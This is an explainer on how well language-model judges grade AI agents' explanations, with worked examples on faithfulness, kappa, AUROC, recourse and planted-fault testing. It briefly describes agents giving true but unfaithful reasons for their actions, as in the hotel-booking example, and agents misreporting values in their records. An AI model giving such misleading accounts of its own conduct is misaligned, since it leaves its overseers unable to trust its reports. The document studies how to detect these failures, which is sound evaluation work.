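# How reliable language models are as judges of AI agents' explanations, and why one judge is not enough

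## What it means for one model to grade another's explanation

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a website, a code base or a game, and uses the result of each action to choose the next one. People who build, audit or use agents often want to know why an agent acted as it did, so they have it write an explanation, a text that gives the reason for a decision or action. The agent may write it before, during or after the action. To check large numbers of explanations, researchers have a second language model, the judge, grade them. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

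Like any measuring instrument, a judge can give different readings of the same explanation, or it can consistently measure the wrong thing. The terms for distinguishing these failures come mostly from statistics, software testing and the social sciences.

### Why the grading falls to a model

Explaining an agent's behavior involves more than explaining a single prediction. According to *From Features to Actions* (2026), a conventional predictive model turns one input into one output, and an explanation has to account for that one step. An agent produces a trajectory of internal states, actions and observations, and its success or failure depends on the whole trajectory. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file at step 40 may have made its mistake at step 6, when it misread a folder name, so an explanation of step 40 alone could be accurate and still miss the original error.

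The software around an agent usually keeps a log of these steps, called an execution trace. These traces are often too long and complex to inspect easily, especially for people without technical training, according to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system turns a trace into a structured report and a short narrative. Both people and a language-model judge then graded the results for faithfulness, exhaustiveness, linguistic quality and overall satisfaction.

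Human graders remain the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, calls human checking of every intermediate step impractical at scale. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) scored 141,750 explanations that models wrote when a rule system denied someone's request. A person spending one minute on each would need about 59 forty-hour weeks.

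Older automatic methods are cheap but do not suit free text. They count the words a text shares with a reference answer, and Yu notes that these counts often correlate poorly with human judgment on open-ended tasks. For example, "It was the nearest hotel" and "nothing else lay within walking distance" give much the same reason but share no words. Adding "not" to the first sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes the count. A language model can handle both cases, and usually costs less than a human grader.

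### One grading call

Suppose an agent books hotels for a company's staff, and a manager tells it to find a room for a colleague with a morning meeting. The agent searches a booking site, receives three listings, books the Harbour Hotel and writes, "I chose the Harbour because it is a five-minute walk from the meeting."

To grade this explanation, a program assembles one long prompt for the judge from the manager's request, the log of the search, the three listings, the booking and the explanation. The prompt then sets out a criterion (for instance, whether the listings support the reason), a scale from 1 to 5 with an explanation of the numbers, and a format for the reply. The judge replies, perhaps with a 5 and a sentence of comment, and the program extracts the number. A rule the researchers chose beforehand, such as "4 or 5 passes", turns the number into a verdict.

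In Arunkumar V's study, the prompt contains the facts of the request, the text of the rules, a sentence on how the rules combine, the decision, the things the applicant cannot change, and the explanation. The judge gives the explanation three scores, each a whole number from 1 to 5, for whether the stated reasons are true of the case, whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation is overall. It replies in a machine-readable format at "temperature 0", meaning the model always picks its most probable next word, which removes most of the variation between runs.

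Other designs change one or more of these parts. A judge can score one item at a time, choose the better of two, or work through a checklist of small questions. It may also receive a reference, an independent standard such as a correct answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of using language models as judges, describes the judge as a function that takes in a type of comparison, a criterion, an item and an optional reference, and returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For agents, the supporting material matters a good deal. If the prompt includes the listings, the judge can compare "a five-minute walk" with the stated distance, but otherwise it can only estimate how plausible the sentence sounds.

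The judge's stated reason helps a person spot a misreading, especially if the judge must point to its evidence. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *TriEx* (2026), a study of poker-playing agents, the judge had to quote the words behind each score. But the stated reason is itself an explanation written by a language model, and a sensible one is weak evidence that the judge reached its score sensibly. Chehbouni and colleagues report that asking judges to reason step by step can bring their scores closer to human ones. The studies behind that finding checked the judges' reasoning for coherence or consistency at most, and none tested whether the reasoning had produced the score.

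### True, plausible and faithful explanations

Here, an explanation is true if the facts it cites are correct, plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility and faithfulness in similar terms and treats them as separate. Truth is separate too, because an explanation can cite correct facts that had nothing to do with the decision.

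Suppose that engineers rerun the hotel agent many times with altered listings. Changing the price or the location of the Harbour makes no difference to the booking. Changing its number of reviews does. The agent, it turns out, takes the number of reviews (212) for the guest rating and books whichever hotel has the highest figure. The Harbour has 40 rooms and is the most expensive of the three. The agent might have explained its choice in any of these ways:

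| Explanation of the booking | True | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Harbour has 40 rooms." | yes | no | no |
| "The Harbour was the cheapest of the three." | no | yes | no |
| "The Harbour has a guest rating of 212 out of 5." | no | no | yes |

The explanation the agent gave, about the five-minute walk, is true and plausible but unfaithful. A judge with the listings in its prompt would have good reason to pass it. The manager would then expect the agent to book near the next meeting too, but it would instead book the hotel with the most reviews, wherever that was. The absurd sentence about a rating of 212 would get the lowest mark, although it is the only one that leads an engineer to the bug. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same general point, that a model can faithfully explain a wrong output and that a convincing explanation can fail to reflect what influenced the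 output. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of human-labelled examples of chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer), criticises existing tests of faithfulness for often conflating it with the correctness of the answer. Researchers also define faithfulness differently. *C2-Faith* (2026), for example, asks whether the written steps genuinely support the answer.

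A judge that receives only text cannot observe the process behind a decision. A second hotel agent, without the bug, could actually choose by distance and still book the same hotel and write the same sentence when given the same request and listings. The judge's prompt would be identical for both agents, so it would give the judge no basis for passing one and failing the other, even though only the second agent's explanation is faithful. The two agents would choose differently from each other on some other listings, but the record of a single run does not show this.

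The judge can't get this knowledge from the agent either. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process, so the explanation is unlikely to come from introspection. Adding the agent's chain of thought to the prompt gives the judge more to compare, but the same model wrote that text too. The earlier *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the difficulty of assessing faithfulness to the lack of ground-truth explanations for comparison, and describes how researchers instead measure how outputs change with inputs. The engineers in the hotel case used the same approach.

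A text-only judge can still catch contradictions between an explanation and the log, such as when the agent writes that it compared prices on four sites but the log shows only one. Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful in this sense if it sticks to what the trace records. They state that their system does not assess whether the agent's final answer was correct. An explanation can also pass this faithfulness check and leave out the cause of the decision, as the sentence about the five-minute walk does.

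### Reliability and validity

Chehbouni and colleagues take their framework from measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as political attitudes. Researchers first precisely define the property they want to measure, called the construct, and then turn the definition into a procedure that produces scores. For faithfulness, the definition might be "changing the cited fact would change the decision", and the procedure might be having a judge score explanations on a five-point scale.

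Scores can miss the construct because of random or systematic error. Random error makes repeated measurements disagree, which is a problem of reliability. For example, a judge might give the hotel explanation a 2 on Monday and a 5 on Tuesday. Systematic error pushes scores away from the construct in a consistent direction, which is a problem of validity. If a judge gives the explanation a 5 for faithfulness every day because the distance is correct, its scores are reliable but measure truth instead of faithfulness.

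The critique adopts a list of seven parts of validity. Face validity means only that the scores look reasonable. Content validity means that the procedure covers everything relevant in the construct. Asking only whether the cited facts are true, for example, does not cover everything relevant to faithfulness. A judge has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with another accepted measure, usually human grades. It lacks discriminant validity if something other than the construct, such as fluency, drives its scores. The other three parts concern whether scores predict what they should, whether they fit what researchers already know, and what follows from using them.

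The critique's main charge is that researchers adopted judges faster than they tested them, assuming that judges can stand in for people, evaluate capably, scale, and save money. Most of the evidence for judges is convergent, meaning that it compares their scores with human grades, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that those grades are often unreliable themselves. Their example is SummEval, a widely used set of human-graded summaries. Its graders scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Of three later papers that gave judges the same task, one used the original definition of fluency but added irrelevant material, another wrote its own definition, and another gave none. Their scales ran from 1 to 3, from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100, and some of the judges compared summaries in pairs. Even a high correlation between scores gathered so differently is hard to interpret.

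This position paper is based on a self-described "not exhaustive" review of commonly cited work. It shows where evidence was missing in 2025 but does not estimate how often judges err. Some of the weaknesses it lists are in older models and may have shrunk since. But its argument about what a correlation proves does not depend on how strong the model is, and later experiments support that argument.

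The clearest of these comes from *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims in two ways. Some edits, such as reordering clauses or changing the length, left the right verdict unchanged. Others, such as deleting a hedge or widening the population that a claim covered, changed it. Human annotators, not a model, decided which edits changed the right verdict. The judges kept their verdicts under 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them, so they would have scored well on a test of stability alone. The exact figures may not carry over to agents' explanations, since the claims were scientific statements.

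A stronger judge does not necessarily fix a validity problem. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that set out to count the falsehoods cooperating agents asserted. Its judge counted every statement incompatible with the facts, including agents' reports of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the miscount under the same scoring. The error also varied with the condition being tested, so it biased the comparison in a way that more data would not average out.

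### Two meanings of "oracle"

To find a validity problem, researchers need something to compare the judge with, which many papers call an oracle. The word comes from software testing, where a test oracle supplies the expected result. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, use an exact calculation. They formally describe an environment, such as a slippery grid with an exit and a trap, and a program works through every state to find the probability of reaching the exit after each possible move. If a language model names "left" as the best move from some square, the program can mark the answer right or wrong without relying on anyone's opinion. Arunkumar V's study also uses a calculation, which reapplies the rules to the request to determine whether any change to the facts an explanation cites would turn the denial into an approval.

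In Wang and colleagues' *TriEx*, by contrast, a language model acts as the oracle. It receives the record of a decision and returns an audit. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) found both arrangements in software testing. In 65 of its 83 studies, a language model writes a test that some other mechanism then checks. In 16, the model is the judge, and in the other two it validates an oracle from elsewhere.

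"The judge agreed with the oracle in 90% of cases" describes the judge's accuracy if the oracle is a calculation, but only agreement between two models if the oracle is an auditor. "Reference" is a safer word for the independent standard, whether that is an exact calculation, a fault that researchers planted, a fixed rule-based program or a set of human grades. Even an exact reference can answer only the question it computes. Gross and Spieker's calculation shows which move was best, not why an agent made it, and they treat correct answers about such facts as necessary for faithful explanation. The calculation also needs a formal model of the environment, which most working agents do not have.

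### Measuring a judge against a reference

Suppose 100 explanations have reference labels, 80 sound and 20 faulty, and three judges grade the same set. Judge A passes everything. Judge B ignores the text and flags one explanation in five at random. Judge C flags 15 of the faulty explanations and 8 of the sound ones.

| | Faulty ones flagged (of 20) | Sound ones flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Kappa |
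|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Judge B (on average) | 4 | 16 | 68% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Judge C | 15 | 8 | 87% | 75% | 10% | 0.62 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference. Judge A reaches 80% without finding any faults because most explanations are sound. The detection rate is the share of faulty explanations that a judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound ones that it flags. The two rates should be reported together because a judge that flags every explanation has a perfect detection rate but also a 100% false alarm rate.

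Cohen's kappa puts agreement into one number after allowing for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts, and p_e is the share that would match if judge and reference each passed the same proportion of explanations as they do now, but their verdicts were independent. Judge A passes 100% of explanations and the reference passes 80%, so p_e is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. For Judge C, which passes 77% and flags 23%, p_e is 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.662, and kappa is (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. The seven-point gap in accuracy between the two judges greatly understates how much better Judge C is. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

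A judge with high accuracy can also be wrong in most of its positive verdicts. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a judge had to identify chains of thought that openly stated that a hint in the question had influenced the answer. It was 80% accurate against human labels, but only 36% of its positive verdicts were right (its precision). A second judge had 87% accuracy and 80% precision. The first judge's low precision did limited harm because the study concentrated on negative verdicts, but it would have ruined a count of the positive ones.

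Precision and kappa also depend on how common faults are. Suppose Judge C keeps its detection rate of 75% and its false alarm rate of 10%, but only 2 explanations in 100 are faulty. On average it now flags 1.5 faulty explanations and 9.8 sound ones. Its precision drops from 65% to 13% and its kappa from 0.62 to 0.20. Test sets often contain many more faults than ordinary use does, so kappa on a test set is a poor estimate of kappa in ordinary use.

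Two further measures compare the scores directly, without a pass mark. Spearman correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree in how they rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Yu cites values of 0.8 to 0.9 between the judgments of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and overall human preferences on general chatbot benchmarks. Because only the order counts, a judge that scores every item a full point too high can still have a correlation of 1.

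AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well scores separate good items from bad ones. Pairing each of the 80 sound explanations with each of the 20 faulty ones gives 1,600 pairs. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the sound explanation has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A judge that gives every explanation the same score ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A judge that gives every sound explanation a 5 and every faulty one a 4 gets a perfect 1. But if the pass mark is 4, that judge passes all 100 explanations, so its detection rate is 0.

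## Choosing the question the judge must answer

A judge's validity depends heavily on how the grading prompt words the criterion. In "Is this a good explanation?", "good" could mean that the facts are right, that nothing important is missing, or that a reader could act on the explanation. An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. In Arunkumar V's study of denied requests, judges scored the same explanations on three questions, and all the scores were compared with one exact calculation. The strongest judge ranked the explanations almost perfectly on one question but did little better than guessing on another.

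### A true reason that does not help

The study's main example is a family applying for public housing in the United States. One federal rule bars families with net assets over $100,000, and another bars families that own a home suitable to live in. The family breaks both rules, and either is enough for a denial. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model with the rules and the application in its prompt, wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation.

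Everything in that explanation is true. But if the family brings its assets under $100,000 and reapplies, the agency will turn it down again because it still owns the home. An explanation that mentioned both facts would have helped, since the family could change both.

The explanation doesn't give the person recourse, a way to get a different decision. In the study, an explanation gives recourse if some change to the facts it cites would get the same request approved. A student who wants a Pell grant, a federal grant for low-income students, gets no recourse from a suggestion to apply for another kind of aid.

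### Computing the right answer

In the study's calculation, a "reason" is a set of facts, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees a denial whatever the other facts are. The housing family has two reasons of one fact each, {net assets} and {owned home}. A reason can also combine facts. Under the study's version of the food-assistance rules, an applicant who attends college at least half-time and has no student exemption is ineligible. Neither fact is enough alone, so changing either one removes the reason.

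Let R₁, …, Rₖ be the reasons behind a denial, leaving out facts that define the request itself, and let Δ be the changeable facts that the explanation cites. Then

the explanation gives recourse ⇔ Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k.

The changeable facts the explanation cites must include at least one from every reason for the denial. If the explanation misses a reason entirely, all the facts in that reason stay fixed, and they are enough for a denial. If it includes a fact from each reason, the fixed facts no longer contain a complete reason and can't guarantee a denial, so some change to the cited facts leads to an approval.

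| Facts the explanation cites | Includes one from {net assets} | Includes one from {owned home} | Gives recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets | yes | no | no |
| Owned home | no | yes | no |
| Net assets and income | yes | no | no |
| Net assets and owned home | yes | yes | yes |

The condition also predicts that one true reason will be enough only if it shares a fact with every other reason. Arunkumar V checked this on seven rule systems, which cover access to shared documents and code, the launch of software containers, food assistance, federal student aid and public housing. In six of them, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. In the seventh, which controls access to code, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so any one of them was enough.

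To compute the reference, Arunkumar V wrote each set of rules as a program that takes between five and ten facts and returns "allow" or "deny". The housing program has 2,304 possible applications, few enough to check them all. The program works out the reasons for each denial. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then reads the explanation and lists the facts that the explanation gives as reasons. The program then checks whether changing only those facts could turn the denial into an approval.

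The result is exact only if the list of cited facts is right. Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the human and machine lists led to the same recourse verdict in 95% of cases (kappa 0.91). Most of the disagreements were over explanations that gave recourse according to the machine's list but not the human's (eight, versus one the other way round).

### Three questions about the same explanations

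Twenty models, from small open ones to the strongest commercial ones, wrote the explanations. Three judges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, each graded 20 explanations from each model on each rule system, or 2,800 per judge. All the explanations were for denials that had more than one reason, counted before the study ruled out changes to the request itself. In a single reply, each judge scored whether the stated reasons were true (correctness), whether changing exactly those facts would get the request approved (outcome) and how good the explanation was overall (quality), in that order.

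The AUROC values below show how well each set of scores separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness AUROC | Outcome AUROC | Quality AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

A better judge of correctness would not have solved the problem. A program can check, without a judge, whether an explanation includes a reason that the rule system recorded. For the small open models, this check predicted recourse very well when a denial had one reason (AUROC 0.93) and no better than chance when it had several (0.49). Across all 20 models, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one reason would still have led to another denial. Several judges voting on correctness would have the same weakness.

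The choice of question also affects which model looks best. Gemma-3-12B, another small Google model, gave a recorded reason in 88% of its explanations of these denials but recourse in only 23%. Across the 20 models, the two rates were almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.14. But GPT-6 Luna's average outcome scores put the models in almost the same order as the reference did (0.99).

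Correctness can still be the right question when the goal is, for example, to find explanations that invent a rule. The study does not show how well the judges would do this. Their correctness scores were only slightly better than chance at predicting the result of the program's check for a recorded reason (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56), but the two measure different things, since an explanation can contain only true statements and still omit part of a reason.

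The outcome question was the right one to ask, but not every judge answered it well. It requires applying all the rules to a changed case, which Qwen3.8-27B often failed to do. That model did better on the vaguer quality question, and the study does not explain why. Only the reference showed which of the three judges to trust with the outcome question.

### Questions that share a prompt

The quality scores in the table look surprisingly good for such a broad question, partly because the judges had just answered the outcome question. Arunkumar V took 700 explanations that GPT-6 Luna had already scored for outcome and quality in one prompt, and asked the two questions again in separate calls. The AUROC for outcome hardly changed, from 0.96 to 0.97, but for quality it fell from 0.94 to 0.89. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so in the combined prompt the outcome score it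 had already written could influence its quality score.

The rerun compared questions asked together with questions asked alone. It covered only one judge and did not reverse the order of the questions, so the size of the effect for other judges and orders is unknown. Still, citing the combined quality score as evidence that "judges can assess overall quality" would overstate the result. The quality question did fairly well on its own, perhaps because it included the words "for the person who was denied", which hint at the explanation's purpose.

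### What the recourse score leaves out

Recourse is a generous standard because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it never suggests that change. To test the advice itself, Arunkumar V had a model list the concrete changes each explanation proposed and then ran the rules on the altered request. Three small models wrote these explanations, with instructions to tell the person exactly what to change. The advice worked as written for 59% to 64% of the explanations that gave recourse and at most 2% of those that did not. Nobody checked this second round of extraction by hand.

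The question "Would following this advice, as written, get the request approved?" is therefore stricter than the one the judges answered, and a program can compute its answer too. The study did not ask the judges this question.

An explanation can also pass by citing every changeable fact, relevant or not, so the study separately reports what share of the cited facts belong to a reason for the denial. Applicants cannot reasonably change some facts, such as immigration status. When the study held those fixed too, between 45% and 86% of the multi-reason denials in the three benefit systems had no remedy. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not describe real applicants.

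The judges also had favorable conditions, since a careful reader could work out every answer from the prompt. Many agents make decisions that follow no written rules, and it is not reasonable to expect judges to reach an AUROC of 0.97 on those decisions.

### A detailed rubric can still fail

Replacing a vague question with a longer one does not always make a judge reliable. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested judges with a very detailed rubric and got poor results. They gave six models questions about policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions, along with the relevant rules and facts. Judges then graded the models' written reasoning for completeness.

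To count as complete, a justification had to use the required rules, reach the right judgment on every required condition, support those judgments with evidence, combine them properly and end with the right answer. On average, 40% of correct answers had incomplete justifications.

This is stricter than asking whether the reasoning proves the answer. In one contract case, the answer was "no" if any of three conditions failed. The model judged all three correctly and concluded "no" from the one that failed. That argument is valid, but the benchmark labels it incomplete because the final step does not mention the other two conditions. Such cases do not account for most of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the check on how judgments combine, the average share of incomplete justifications only fell to 36%.

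The rubric stated all five checks, including the need to cover conditions that no longer affect the answer. Each judge gave a single probability that a response passed all five. Over all responses, the best of the 18 judges and scoring models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, reached an AUROC of 0.71. But every wrong answer counts as incomplete, so a judge can score well just by spotting wrong answers. On correct answers alone, GPT-6.1 Sol's AUROC fell to 0.56, and the highest of the 18 was 0.57.

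Most judges passed nearly every justification. Llama-3.1-70B, an older Meta model, flagged 10% of the incomplete justifications and 2% of the complete ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b flagged 37% of the incomplete ones, but also 31% of the complete ones.

One regulation case shows the kind of gap the judges missed. To qualify for a benefit, a soldier had to have been treated for a disability and be likely to be discharged because of it. The facts stated only that the applicant's father had served in the army and lost a leg. A model wrote, "He lost a leg, likely discharged," and concluded that there was not enough evidence to decide. The conclusion was correct because nothing showed that he had been treated, but the judgment about discharge had no support. Three judges put the probability that this justification was complete between 0.90 and 0.98.

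Errors in the labels could explain some of the weak results. Three legal professionals reviewed 720 responses, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 87% of cases (kappa 0.74). But a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on such labels reached an AUROC of 0.69 on correct answers, and 0.67 against the human labels. The written reasoning therefore contains usable evidence of completeness that the untrained judges mostly missed.

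These two studies can't show that the outcome question would have helped these judges, because they differ in several ways. They used different explanations and different references. Zhao and colleagues also combined five checks in one number, and their judges had to work out which conditions the justification needed to cover. Neither study isolates the cause, but Zhao and colleagues suggest scoring the checks separately as a next step.

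Completeness and recourse are also different goals. In Arunkumar V's study, 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete. This can happen when one fact belongs to two reasons or when an explanation cites only half of a two-fact reason. A complete explanation gives an applicant no practical help if one of the reasons rests on facts they cannot change. An auditor checking the record of a decision may need completeness, while the applicant mainly needs recourse.

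### Deciding which changes should matter

Before anyone can test whether a judge responds to the right things, the question has to settle what the right things are. Chen and colleagues, whose judges kept their verdicts under harmless edits but missed most of the important ones, express this as a pair of conditions. Let J(x) be a judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) the same text after an edit. A valid judge satisfies

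J(T(x)) = J(x) if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged,

J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) if the edit changes the right answer.

Whether an edit should affect the verdict depends on the criterion. Rewriting a sentence in a more formal style should affect a verdict on its tone, but not on whether it overstates the evidence. The size of the edit doesn't show whether the verdict should change. Replacing "some" with "all" changes only one word, but it can make a sound claim unsound.

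Three annotators decided which edits changed the right answer, without knowing which version was the original. The researchers had decided beforehand to drop any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time, and two types fell below that threshold. For edits that added a phrase restating something already in the sentence, agreement was only 40%, largely because one annotator thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim about it. The instructions had not settled that point. If careful people disagree this much, the question has no agreed right answer, so we can't use it to measure a judge's accuracy.

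The study also shows that a single score on a broad question, such as whether a text overstates its evidence, can hide differences in how well judges notice each kind of overstatement. A claim can cover too many cases, as in "all basins" instead of "this basin", or sound too certain, as in "improves" instead of "may improve". The seven judges noticed 38% of the edits that widened a claim but only 26% of those that made it more certain. They noticed deleted hedges least often, at 21%. Most of the judges were small models, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of all the important edits, so stronger judges may do better.

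### From a vague criterion to a checkable question

The steps below combine methods from these three studies, but nobody has tested the combined procedure. The example is the hotel agent that booked the Harbour because of its number of reviews but gave the five-minute walk as its reason. The vague criterion is "Does the explanation reflect why the agent booked this hotel?"

1. **Decide what someone will do with the explanation.** The housing family needs to know what to change before it reapplies. The manager wants to predict which hotel the agent will book next time.

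2. **Turn that use into a question about a specific result.** For the hotel, one such question is "If the Harbour were a forty-minute walk away and nothing else changed, would the agent still book it?" If it would, the explanation fails. The wording needs care, since similar questions can have different answers. Whether a chain of thought mentions a hint, for example, is a different matter from whether the answer depended on it.

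3. **Find a way to get the answer without the judge, at least for a sample.** For the housing application, a program reapplies the rules. For the hotel, engineers change the distance in the listing and rerun the agent. If no such method exists, choose a narrower question, such as whether the listing gives the walk as five minutes, and report the result as a score for truth rather than faithfulness.

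4. **Check that the prompt contains enough to answer the question.** The log of one booking is not enough here, but a judge could make a better guess from logs of many bookings. If those are unavailable, the question may have a checkable answer that the judge has no basis for giving.

5. **Write pairs of examples and have people agree on the answers.** Each pair should differ in one respect. In some pairs the difference should change the right answer, and in others it should not. Several people should answer independently, without knowing which example is the edited one. If they often disagree, rewrite the question before testing any judge.

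6. **Ask about one property in each call.** If several properties matter, score each separately and decide beforehand how to combine the scores. The evidence for separate calls is thin, but they at least show how well a judge handles each question alone. A lower score in a separate call, as with GPT-6 Luna's quality ratings, may be the more honest one.

7. **Test the judge where an easier question has a different answer.** For housing, that means explanations that are true but give no recourse. For the hotel, it means explanations that match the listing but cite a detail the agent ignored. Report the results on these cases separately, because a good average over all cases can come entirely from the easy ones, as it largely did for the judges of completeness.

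## Testing the judge on explanations with planted faults

To measure a judge's detection and false alarm rates, researchers need to know which explanations are faulty. One way to be sure is to create the faults. Software engineers have done this for about fifty years in "mutation testing", where they put small bugs into a working program and see whether its tests catch them.

### How to build the test

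1. **Collect sound explanations.** What counts as sound depends on the question. If the question is whether the listings support the stated reason, the hotel agent's sentence about the five-minute walk is sound, even though it is unfaithful. This step needs care. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. If they had used these notes as sound examples, a judge that noticed a real discrepancy would have been marked down for a false alarm.

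2. **Plant one fault in a copy of each explanation.** For example, change "five-minute walk" to "two-minute walk" and record the change. Use several kinds of fault, because judges miss some kinds far more often than others. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines nine ways to degrade a correct record of an agent's actions.

3. **Check that the fault is really there.** Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note. Only 71 attempts passed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

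4. **Add some harmless edits.** Otherwise a judge could do well by reacting to clumsy rewriting. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, included 60 records with only harmless changes, such as fields in a different order.

5. **Have the judge grade every version separately.** Mix the versions together, use the same prompt for all of them, and don't reveal which ones contain faults.

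6. **Count the flags.** The damaged explanations give the detection rate and the undamaged ones the false alarm rate. The first minus the second is the judge's discrimination. It is 0 if the judge flags both groups equally often and 1 if it makes no mistakes.

Some judges flag almost everything. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted 300 faults in the records of a scripted customer-support agent. One small judge flagged 99% of the faulty records, but also all 100 sound ones. A larger judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, did not change the reply, so the judge's prompt was the same with or without the fault. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, because it flagged the same replies when nothing was wrong.

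### Illogical steps in mathematical reasoning

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, applied the method to chains of thought. They started from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human labels on individual steps of language models' math solutions, and kept 450 solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps.

They picked one step at random from the middle of each solution and had a language model rewrite it to look plausible but no longer follow from the steps before it. For example, "add 19x" became "subtract 19x". Three judges, all 2025 models, then received the solution up to that step and graded whether the step followed. The judges also graded the original steps.

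| Judge | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest detection rate but the lowest discrimination, because it rejected almost three in ten sound steps. It ranks below GPT-4.1 when missed faults and false alarms count equally, but someone who cares much more about missed faults might prefer DeepSeek-V3.1. o4-mini would usually be a better choice than either, because it raised about a third as many false alarms as DeepSeek-V3.1 and the difference between their detection rates was not statistically significant.

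The steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It detected 93% to 95% of the edits that swapped a number or an operator, but only 81% of the 37 edits that moderately reworded the step. Agents usually explain themselves in prose, so o4-mini may catch a smaller share of the faults in their explanations.

Ghafouri found a similar trade-off among six judges of agents that worked in a simulated hospital records system. The judge with the highest detection rate, gpt-oss 120B, flagged 96% of the faulty records and 14% of the sound ones. Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faulty records and 3% of the sound ones. When Ghafouri compared each faulty record with its original, the two judges were about equally good at telling them apart.

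The evidence in the prompt mattered more than the choice between these two judges. On average, the six judges flagged 39% of sound records when they saw only the agent's actions, but 7% when they also saw the hospital system's responses. Adding the agent's written reasoning did not make the judges better overall at telling sound records from faulty ones, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a clinical value.

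### Noticing a fault and locating it

An auditor usually wants to know both whether and where an explanation goes wrong. Mittal and Arike gave the same judges whole solutions and asked them to find the first step that did not follow, if any.

| Judge | Flagged the damaged solution | Named the right step | Flagged the sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
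| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges noticed that something was wrong far more often than they found the planted step. They also flagged 40% to 55% of the sound solutions, so in some of the apparent detections they were probably objecting to a correct step. On average, each of the three judges pointed to a step before the planted one. Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

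A judge has many chances to raise a false alarm when it checks a whole solution. If it had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, it would flag about three-quarters of sound 13-step solutions. The prompts may also have contributed to the false alarms. The published templates for these two tasks have a place for the solution steps but not for the math problem, so a sound step that used a number from the problem could look unsupported.

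When a judge flagged a damaged solution, it still named a step within two steps of the planted fault 76% to 81% of the time, so a person would know roughly where to start reading.

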